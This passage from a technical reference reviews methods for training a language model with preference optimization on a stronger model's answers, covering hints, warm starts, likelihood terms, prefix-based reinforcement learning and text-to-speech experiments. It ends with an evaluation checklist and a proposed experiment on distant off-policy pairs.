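The full loss adds two terms to a version of DPO that accounts for the severity of the hallucination. One trains the learner to predict without the hint what it would predict with the hint, and the other keeps the reference answer probable.

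Zhao and Li trained LLaVA-1.5 models on 4,000 examples. On AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions, the share of answers with hallucinations fell from 34.7% to 10.5% for the seven-billion-parameter model and from 31.8% to 11.9% for the larger one. The best earlier DPO method they list, OPA-DPO, reached 11.6% and 12.8%, but those figures come from the OPA-DPO paper. The smaller model's answers also covered slightly fewer of the objects in the images, 49.5% instead of 51.6%, so some of its improvement may come from less complete descriptions.

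The ablations are more informative because they hold the setup constant. The table gives AMBER hallucination rates.

| Version | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Hints from GPT-4V | 10.5% | 11.9% |
| Hints from Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| No hints | 14.5% | 15.6% |
| Reference answer as the chosen one | 16.1% | 17.7% |

Hints from an eight-billion-parameter critic provided most of the benefit, so they need not come from a very strong model. Using the outside answer directly as the chosen answer was worse than using no hints. This is some of the clearest evidence that a learner can gain more from its own corrected answer than from the answer that inspired the correction, though it comes from one task and one model family.

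Zhao and Li overstate the case when they call the method strictly on-policy. The learner samples the chosen answer with the hint present, but the loss evaluates it without the hint, as in rewriting. If an answer has a log-probability of −150 nats with the hint and −170 without it, DPO uses −170. Their proof that hints widen the margin uses the probability with the hint, so it does not establish that hints widen the margin in the actual loss.

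In *CoTD-PO*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2025) limit outside help to preference scores, which stand in for the teacher's distribution while the student samples its own reasoning. They report better and more varied answers than with imitation. But scores alone cannot supply a solution that the student never samples, whereas a hint may lead to one.

### Fine-tuning before DPO

Supervised fine-tuning on the stronger model's answers before DPO changes the reference model as well as the learner. In the earlier example, the stronger model's answer began 60 nats behind the learner's own, and the best policy at β = 0.1 left it 40 nats behind. If fine-tuning first narrows the gap to 10 nats and DPO uses the fine-tuned model as its reference, the same reward difference puts the stronger model's answer 10 nats ahead.

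*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined this warm start with cross-source pairs. It used about 192,000 prompts with answers by GPT-5-Chat, and sampled one answer to each prompt from the learner before any training. The learner then imitated GPT-5-Chat's answers for three epochs. One epoch of DPO followed at β = 0.1, always with GPT-5-Chat's answer as chosen and the learner's earlier answer as rejected.

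The SODA experiments tested four learners, with three to eight billion parameters, on four sets of prompts. GPT-4o rated each answer alongside one of its own, with a score of 50 meaning parity. The average score was 46.9 before training, 47.8 after imitation alone and 50.1 with SODA. An adversarial method, which trains a second network to tell the learner's answers from the stronger model's, averaged 49.2. Training a seven-billion-parameter learner took about 40 hours with the adversarial method and about four with SODA.

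For two of the learners, most of DPO's benefit over imitation alone disappeared when the rejected answers were not the learner's own mistakes. On one set of prompts, they scored 49.2 and 49.1 when the rejected answers were their own, 48.0 and 48.2 when another small model wrote them, and 47.7 and 46.9 when GPT-4o-mini wrote deliberately bad ones. Imitation alone gave 47.5 and 47.6.

SODA assigns the chosen and rejected roles by source, a design that failed in experiments by He and colleagues and in InCo-DPO's forced-pairing test. These results don't necessarily conflict, because SODA beat imitation, while InCo-DPO's forced pairs lost to on-policy DPO, a baseline Chen and colleagues did not test. They also report no run of DPO without the warm start, so the warm start's contribution is unknown.

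The judge may also reward GPT-5-Chat's style. It scored the trained Llama-3.1-8B above GPT-5-Chat on all four sets of prompts, though the smaller model is unlikely to be more capable. A learner could score well by copying its teacher's style without solving harder problems.

Tiwari and colleagues tested the warm start more directly, on maths problems with checkable answers. They hypothesised that DPO might fail when the student gives the chosen answers a low probability, and that fine-tuning the student to make those answers more likely might fix this. They fine-tuned the student on problems that the teacher always solved during its own training, then used DPO on problems that the teacher solved only sometimes. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 with an eight-billion-parameter teacher.

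| Student | Before | DPO alone | Warm start alone | Warm start, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.3% | 48.6% | 42.4% | 47.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 55.1% | 60.1% | 62.3% | 63.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.8% | 7.4% | 16.7% | 16.6% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 37.9% | 46.9% | 52.6% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.7% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 78.4% |

As discussed earlier, DPO alone failed on Gemma and LFM, which fits the first part of the hypothesis. Support for the second part is mixed. The warm start fixed Gemma's failure, but DPO then added nothing. With the other maths teacher, Gemma scored 17.1% with the full recipe, below the 18.6% from plain fine-tuning on one random correct answer per problem. For LFM, DPO added 1.5 points after the warm start. A developer whose learner fails under DPO should therefore compare the two-stage recipe with fine-tuning alone.

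The warm start did make DPO less sensitive to the length limit on its training examples. When Tiwari and colleagues doubled that limit, DPO alone got worse, while the two-stage results changed little for most students.

They also found that choosing among the teacher's answers, which takes less work, makes them easier to learn from. The teacher often solved a problem in several ways. Compared with picking at random, picking the answers with the highest average log-probability per token under the teacher raised accuracy by 1.5 points with fine-tuning and 1.7 with DPO. These answers also tended to be likely under the students. For fine-tuning, picking the answer most likely under the student added about another point, but the developer must score every answer with every student.

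Imitation can also make a learner worse. In *Mind the Gap*, ordinary fine-tuning on reference solutions lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average maths accuracy from 15.4% to 11.4%. Fine-tuning on rewritten data instead raised it to 19.1%, so a developer can combine the two remedies by warming up the learner on text closer to its own.

### Adding a likelihood term

A developer who doesn't want a separate stage can add the imitation objective to DPO itself:

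$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\frac{\lambda}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The extra term pushes up the chosen answer's probability however large the margin is, so it works against likelihood displacement and continues to do so after DPO's own gradient has faded. For a 300-token chosen answer with β = 0.1 and λ = 1, DPO multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability by 0.05 at the first update, and the likelihood term adds 0.0033 to that multiplier. After the margin has grown by 34 nats, the two contributions are equal. After 50 nats, DPO contributes 0.0007, and the likelihood term is five times as strong.

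A drawback is that the term keeps training the learner to copy the chosen answer, including its style and mistakes. It therefore suits pairs whose chosen answers are good in absolute terms, not just better than the rejected ones.

Direct evidence for this remedy on a stronger model's answers is thin. The closest comes from Zhao and Li, whose loss includes a related term for the reference answer:

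$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_{\text{ref}})-\delta\big)$$

Here $y_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer and $\delta$ is a constant, which they set to zero. Unlike the plain likelihood term, this term weakens as the answer becomes more probable than it was under the reference model. Removing the term raised the hallucination rate from 10.5% to 13.2% for the smaller model and from 11.9% to 13.4% for the larger. It also lowered the share of objects mentioned by 3.8 and 2.8 points, respectively.

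The same reference answers did harm when used as the chosen answers in pairs but helped in this separate term. This may be because the term does not contrast them with the learner's text, so the learner is less likely to exaggerate differences in style.

Other comparisons are less favourable to adding a supervised term. Razin and colleagues prevented displacement better by filtering out similar pairs, and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* did better by moving difficult pairs into supervised training altogether.

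### Prefixes in reinforcement learning with checkable answers

The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning on maths and code, which doesn't use preference pairs. The learner keeps generating new answers, several for each problem. A program checks them, and training raises the probability of those that score above the average for that problem. If every answer fails, all the scores equal the average, so the learner learns nothing from that problem.

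Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, studied 1,000 such problems, chosen because Llama-3.1-8B had failed all 512 attempts at each. They kept sampling until they had one correct solution per problem. They first tried training on these solutions directly. Supervised fine-tuning made the learner's outputs much less varied, which limited what later reinforcement learning could discover. Importance weighting produced noisy gradients and sudden spikes.

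Their alternative, PrefixRL, uses the solutions only as starting points. It cuts each one at three random places between 40% and 80% of its length, and the learner completes the solution from each cut. Training updates the learner only on the tokens it generated. The original problems, without prefixes, make up a quarter of the training set.

A theorem shows that any policy that maximises the combined objective is also optimal on the original problems, even though training includes altered ones. It assumes that some policy the model can represent reproduces all the saved solutions. That policy solves every original problem and completes every prefix correctly, so it maximises both parts of the objective at once. Any other policy that maximises the combined objective must therefore maximise both parts too.

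PrefixRL reached the same training accuracy as the best baseline, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, with half the computation, even counting the computation used to find the solutions. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, its first-attempt accuracy was 12 percentage points higher than that baseline's. Solutions from a Qwen model worked about as well for the Llama learner as the learner's own solutions, so the method does not depend on text the learner is likely to write.

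Skills learned on prefixed problems also carried over to problems without a prefix. When Setlur and colleagues trained only on prefixed problems, accuracy improved first at the prefix lengths used in training, then at shorter ones, and finally with no prefix. This took many more training steps when all the prefixes were very long. The learner also did more than copy the borrowed approach. On one problem, most prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, but during training the learner used it less and turned to another theorem that it had rarely tried.

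This supports the idea behind InCo-DPO, since a pair with a shared opening also trains only the continuation. But it also suggests a limit, because in the examples Setlur and colleagues plotted, the learner's accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix reached a key step, and then jumped. An eight-token prefix can change the tone or direction of an answer, but it will rarely contain the missing step of a hard proof.

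Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MOER*, shorten the prefix as training proceeds. At first the learner sees all of an expert's reasoning, written by DeepSeek-R1. The share falls to 55% halfway through the shortening, and by the end the learner sees only the first 10%. If a completion leads to a wrong answer, the method replaces it with the expert's full solution.

Without the replacement, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed, and the average score on six maths benchmarks was 46.2 instead of 49.1. Shortening the prefix helped less. A version that always used the full expert solution scored 48.6.

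Zhong and colleagues also found that completions after an expert prefix had much lower token probabilities than ordinary on-policy text. The learner wrote them, but from a point it would rarely have reached by itself. The researchers therefore treat these completions as off-policy and reduce the gradient for any token whose probability is below 0.1, so a token at 0.02 gets a fifth of the usual weight. Treating the completions as on-policy made late training unstable and lowered the score slightly, to 48.9. InCo-DPO's completions are probably less affected because its openings are so short.

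Their baselines also compare fine-tuning before reinforcement learning with adding a supervised loss during it. Reinforcement learning alone averaged 45.5 on maths. Adding the supervised loss lowered the average to 40.1, while fine-tuning first raised it to 48.2. However, fine-tuning first scored 44.8 on general reasoning, compared with 57.3 for reinforcement learning alone and 59.0 for MOER.

### Choosing a remedy

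| Remedy | What it needs | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | The stronger model's first few tokens and a reward model | Sampling several answers per prompt | Openings that lead past a justified refusal |
| Rewriting | Complete answers, and a suitable prompt or trained reviser | Extra generation, plus any reviser training | Text that is still improbable without the reference |
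| Hints | A critic and, in RPO, reference answers | A critique and a second answer per prompt | Poor hints, or improvement that depends on the hint |
| Warm start | Complete answers from the stronger model | A round of fine-tuning before DPO | Forgetting and less varied answers |
| Likelihood term | Chosen answers worth imitating | Tuning λ | Copying style and mistakes |
| Prefixes in reinforcement learning | Correct solutions and an automatic checker | Sampling throughout training | Collapse if failed completions stay in the data |

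## Judging whether the learner gained from the stronger model

To find out whether one of these remedies worked, a developer needs three separate measurements: how good the stronger model's answers are, how probable they become under the learner, and how good the learner's own answers are after training. The learner may make an excellent answer more probable by copying its phrasing, yet write no better than before. It may also improve while the excellent answer becomes less probable, because DPO rewards only the margin between the two answers in a pair.

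Vu and colleagues made all three measurements in text-to-speech. Their learners generate speech as a sequence of tokens, so preference losses apply as they do to text. They trained two models, CosyVoice (300 million parameters) and GPT-SoVITS, on two kinds of expert speech: human recordings from the LibriTTS dataset and synthetic speech from the larger Qwen3-TTS. The rejected answer in every pair was the learner's own. Their main score was the word error rate, which compares an automatic transcript of the speech with the intended text.

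The expert speech has to be converted into the learner's tokens before training, which can damage it. The synthetic speech's error rate rose from 2.7% to 2.9% after conversion, still well below CosyVoice's 4.2%. The human recordings lost most of their advantage in conversion, so a developer who checked only the originals would have overrated them as training data.

### APO-zero and NCA

Besides DPO and WPO, the speech experiments used two losses that score the chosen and rejected answers separately. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, introduced APO-zero for data whose chosen answers are better than what the learner writes:

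$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}=1-\sigma\big(\beta\Delta(y_w)\big)+\sigma\big(\beta\Delta(y_l)\big)$$

As before, $\Delta(y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability relative to the reference model. Suppose β is 0.1 and the margin has grown by 20 nats. If the chosen answer gained 10 nats and the rejected one lost 10, the APO-zero loss is 0.54. If the chosen answer lost 10 nats and the rejected one lost 30, the APO-zero loss is 0.78. The DPO loss is 0.13 in both cases. A companion loss, APO-down, lowers the probability of both answers and suits learners whose own answers are already better than the chosen ones.

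Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA) comes from Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*. They derive it from the task of guessing whether an answer came from the best policy or from the reference model. For a preference pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta(y_w)\big)-\tfrac12\log\sigma\big(-\beta\Delta(y_w)\big)-\tfrac12\log\sigma\big(-\beta\Delta(y_l)\big)$$

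The first term raises the chosen answer's probability, the second limits that rise, and the third lowers the rejected answer's probability. The first two balance when $\beta\Delta(y_w)=\log 2$, which is a gain of 6.9 nats at β = 0.1. NCA therefore protects the chosen answer from likelihood displacement, but it would not make a distant answer reachable, since an answer that starts at −450 nats would settle near −443.

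### Direct training and the bridge route

Vu and colleagues compared two ways to train the learner. Direct training used the complete expert speech as the chosen answer for two epochs. The bridge route used bridge answers for the first epoch, in which the expert wrote the first 40–80% of the tokens and the learner finished the utterance. These were built as in InCo-DPO, but with much longer openings. The second epoch used the complete expert speech, paired with fresh rejected answers from the partly trained learner.

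To choose the expert's share, they defined a support score. Let $\bar\ell(y)$ be an answer's average log-probability per token under the learner, $y_o$ the learner's own answer and $y_b$ the bridge answer:

$$s=\min\big(1,\;e^{-g}\big),\qquad g=\bar\ell(y_o)-\bar\ell(y_b)$$

If the learner's own answer averages −2.5 nats per token and the bridge answer −2.9, the gap is 0.4 and the score is 0.67. The rule is to compute the median score at expert shares of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, then use the largest share with a median of at least 0.5. That threshold is a heuristic. The shares used in training differed from the ones given by the rule, so the results do not test it.

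The table gives CosyVoice's word error rates on LibriTTS at β = 0.1. The rate before training was 3.87%. The numbers in brackets are changes in the log-probability of the complete expert speech, in nats per token.

| Loss | Recordings, direct | Recordings, bridge | Synthetic, direct | Synthetic, bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.59% (−0.35) | 4.26% (−0.23) | 3.27% (−0.32) | 4.27% (−0.16) |
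| WPO | 4.81% (−0.30) | 4.18% (−0.10) | 3.22% (−0.27) | 4.29% (−0.13) |
| APO-zero | 3.73% (+0.08) | 3.80% (+0.05) | 3.32% (+0.15) | 3.38% (+0.15) |
| NCA | 3.76% (+0.03) | 3.78% (+0.02) | 3.62% (+0.04) | 3.48% (+0.04) |

With human recordings, DPO and WPO made CosyVoice worse, and the bridge route only reduced the damage. With synthetic speech, direct DPO and WPO gave the lowest error rates in the table, although the expert speech became less probable. The bridge route kept the expert speech more probable but gave higher error rates than the untrained model. APO-zero and NCA improved slightly on the untrained model in every case, and the route made little difference to their results.

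APO-zero and NCA were also much less sensitive to β than DPO and WPO. When Vu and colleagues lowered β to 0.01 in direct training on recordings, the error rate rose to 29.78% with DPO and 25.57% with WPO, but stayed at 3.77% with APO-zero and 3.67% with NCA. The same β does not produce equally strong updates under different losses, and testing two values is not enough to establish a safe range. Still, a developer who changes β with DPO or WPO should expect to check the outputs again.

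The log-probability of the learner's original answers was no better a guide to quality. At β = 0.01, it fell by 9.2 nats per token with APO-zero, which barely changed the error rate, and by 8.4 with WPO, which ruined the speech.

GPT-SoVITS shows the opposite mismatch between fit and quality. Direct APO-zero training on recordings raised the log-probability of the expert speech by 0.14 nats per token, but the error rate on LibriTTS rose from 9.50% to 11.78%. On a second test set, SEED TTS Eval, the same model's error rate fell from 4.27% to 3.83%.

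Direct DPO on recordings raised GPT-SoVITS's LibriTTS error rate to 18.12%, while the reported rate with the bridge route is 9.50%. This is weak evidence that the bridge route avoids the increase, because the bridge results for DPO, APO-zero and NCA all match the untrained model exactly on error rate, speaker similarity and predicted speech quality, even though training had changed the models' likelihoods. The untrained model's scores may have been entered in those rows by mistake.

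### What went wrong in the second phase

With synthetic speech, the bridge route's gain under DPO disappeared in the second epoch. On a shared set of 1,000 utterances, the first epoch cut CosyVoice's error rate from 3.91% to 3.19%, slightly below the 3.30% that direct training reached in two epochs. The second epoch raised it to 4.23%, an increase with a 95% confidence interval of 0.68 to 1.50 points. The error rate with WPO also rose in the second epoch, from 3.31% to 4.33%, while the rates with APO-zero and NCA each changed by only 0.01 points.

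Vu and colleagues suggest that the new rejected answers were the problem. They came from a learner that had already improved, so training against them may have undone some of what it had just learned. In the second epoch of DPO, the rejected answers became much less probable, while the probability of the expert speech hardly changed. However, APO-zero and NCA also made their rejected answers less probable, without harm.

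The recorded likelihoods suggest another possible cause. The reference model was still the original learner, and after the first epoch of DPO the complete expert speech was 0.16 nats per token less probable than under that reference, or 32 nats less for a 200-token utterance. At β = 0.1, a pair containing such an utterance would start the second epoch with a gradient weight of 0.96 or more, instead of the usual 0.5. After an epoch of APO-zero or NCA, by contrast, the expert speech was slightly more probable than under the reference.

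Neither explanation is established, because the second epoch changed the chosen answers, replaced the rejected ones and restarted the optimiser all at once. Identifying the cause would require separate runs that change one of these at a time. Drift from the original model does not explain the result either, because direct DPO ended with a larger KL divergence from that model than the bridge route did, yet had the lower error rate.

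### How far the speech results carry over to text

The mismatch between fit and quality also occurs in text. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 18.8% to 21.7% while the chosen answers became less probable. Much of the fall came from a few tokens. In a typical answer, the log-probability of the most affected token fell by about 10 nats, while most tokens changed by less than 2.5. This may explain how the learner can improve while the whole answer becomes less probable.

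Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that making the better answers more likely did not reliably raise the win rates of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and could lower them. Models that gave these answers a higher likelihood tended to recall facts better, while those that gave them a slightly lower likelihood tended to produce more varied output.

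D'Oosterlinck and colleagues ran the experiment closest to direct expert training. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 32,000 pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo's answer was chosen and the learner's own was rejected. In a second dataset, GPT-4 Turbo made small revisions to the learner's answer, and the revised version was chosen. The table shows changes in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers, at the best of 18 checkpoints.

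| Chosen answer | DPO | APO-zero | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | −5.00 | −1.70 | +2.45 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision of the learner's answer | +0.55 | +7.65 | +0.65 |

Training on the two datasets changed the likelihoods of 100 held-out pairs in very similar ways, but the results were quite different. Supervised fine-tuning on the same GPT-4 Turbo answers that made the learner worse under DPO improved it, so those answers contained something useful that DPO did not use. This is some of the best evidence of underuse, although the source of each answer determined whether it was preferred or rejected, so the learner could have told them apart by style. The best-checkpoint scores are also optimistic, because the checkpoints were chosen using the same benchmark.

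APO-zero was stable in speech but not on these pairs. There is more evidence for NCA in text. Chen and colleagues trained a Mixtral-8×7B model on pairs of reasoning answers. DPO lowered its average score on eight reasoning, coding and maths tests from 56.3 to 50.1, while NCA raised it to 57.9. They recommend NCA for reasoning, where good answers are rare and worth following closely, and consider DPO better suited to general instructions.

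The speech experiments provide less evidence about answers that the learner cannot reach. Based on average likelihoods, the support score of the complete recordings would be about 0.80 for CosyVoice and 0.53 for GPT-SoVITS. CosyVoice assigned a higher probability to the synthetic speech than to its own output. The task also has no equivalent of a missing step in a proof, and CosyVoice had little to gain from the recordings because their error rate was 3.40%.

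Vu and colleagues also weighted every pair by $4s(1-s)$, which is zero when the expert speech is at least as probable as the learner's own. Many synthetic pairs may therefore have contributed nothing to CosyVoice's training. In a separate comparison, equal weights worked as well or better for DPO, and about as well for APO-zero.

The broad lesson about measurement carries over, then, but the ranking of losses and routes may not.

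### An evaluation checklist

1. **Compare with the untrained model as well as with DPO.** In the speech experiments, the bridge route cut WPO's error rate on recordings from 4.81% to 4.18%, which looks like a success until one sees that the learner started at 3.87%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same answers is another useful baseline, because it can reveal a signal that the preference loss missed.

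2. **Match both pairs and compute.** Li and Khashabi matched the number of pairs, but acknowledge that on-policy training needs extra computation for sampling. Bridge answers add similar costs. A fair baseline could spend the same budget on more candidates per prompt. Each method should also get an equally thorough search over settings, including its own β.

3. **Repeat the training with several seeds.** In the five-seed experiments of Zhou and colleagues, the standard deviation of the length-controlled win rate reached 1.7 points. If it is 1.5, two single runs must differ by about four points before the difference stands out from the noise. With five runs per method, about two points are enough. The confidence intervals in the speech study cover the choice of test utterances, but not variation between training runs.

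4. **Track the likelihood of fixed answers.** Before training, set aside prompts with one answer from the stronger model and one from the learner, and score the same texts at every checkpoint. Use $\Delta(y)/|y|$, the change per token, to avoid the length bias in totals that *SimPO* (2024) points out, and record the largest fall on a single token too. These numbers help to explain a result, but do not show whether the learner improved.

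5. **Use more than a judge model.** When *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* added a supervised term to DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct, the average on seven knowledge and reasoning tests changed from 2.8 points below the untrained model to 3.9 above it. The length-controlled win rate meanwhile fell from 23.7% to 20.1%. A judge alone would have favoured plain DPO, and the tests alone would have favoured the addition. Tasks with checkable answers should therefore accompany the judge, which should preferably come from a different model family than the stronger model.

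### A direct test of underuse

The following test is this reference's proposal, not a published experiment. It is meant to check whether SimpleMix or WPO wastes the off-policy pairs furthest from the learner.

Start with maths or coding problems that a program can check. Build 30,000 off-policy pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect answer from the stronger model, and 30,000 on-policy pairs. For each off-policy pair, measure the distance from the learner as

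$$d=\bar\ell(y_o)-\bar\ell(y_w)$$

where $\bar\ell(y_o)$ is now averaged over several of the learner's own answers to the same problem. Sort the pairs by $d$ within bands of similar difficulty, so that the most distant third does not simply contain the hardest problems. Then train three versions, with the same on-policy pairs in each:

- **Keep:** use all the off-policy pairs as they are.
- **Drop:** replace the most distant third with an equal number of less distant pairs on new problems.
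- **Bridge:** for the most distant third, let the learner continue the stronger model's opening several times, and pair a correct continuation with an incorrect one. Lengthen the opening until the learner produces both. If it never does, leave the original pair in place and report how often this happened.

The comparison should run each version with both SimpleMix and WPO, using at least five seeds. It should test the learners on new problems that the stronger model solves and the untrained learner almost always fails, and on a general set to detect whether other abilities got worse.

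| Result on the new problems | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Bridge beats keep, and keep equals drop | The method wastes the distant pairs, which contain a signal that the learner can use in another form |
| Bridge beats keep, and keep beats drop | The method uses part of the signal |
| Keep beats drop, and bridge does no better than keep | The method already uses the distant pairs, and bridging adds nothing |
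| Drop beats keep, and bridge beats drop | The distant pairs do harm as written but help once bridged |
| Drop beats keep, and bridge does no better than drop | Discounting or removing the distant pairs is right |
| All three are equal | The pairs may contain nothing useful, or none of the versions can extract it |

If all three versions score the same, supervised fine-tuning on the distant chosen answers would help to explain why. If fine-tuning raises the score, the answers contain a useful signal that all three versions failed to pick up. If it doesn't, the learner may lack the capacity to learn from these answers, or may have nothing left to learn from them.

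Bridging might also help regardless of distance, because it adds more of the learner's own text and mistakes. A fourth version should therefore bridge the nearest third of answers instead. If that helps just as much, the gain is not evidence that the learner has particular trouble learning from distant answers.

The closest precedent is Li and Khashabi's on-policiness filter, which also dropped distant pairs. Their experiment had no bridged version, so it could not distinguish useless pairs from useful ones the learner could not exploit.
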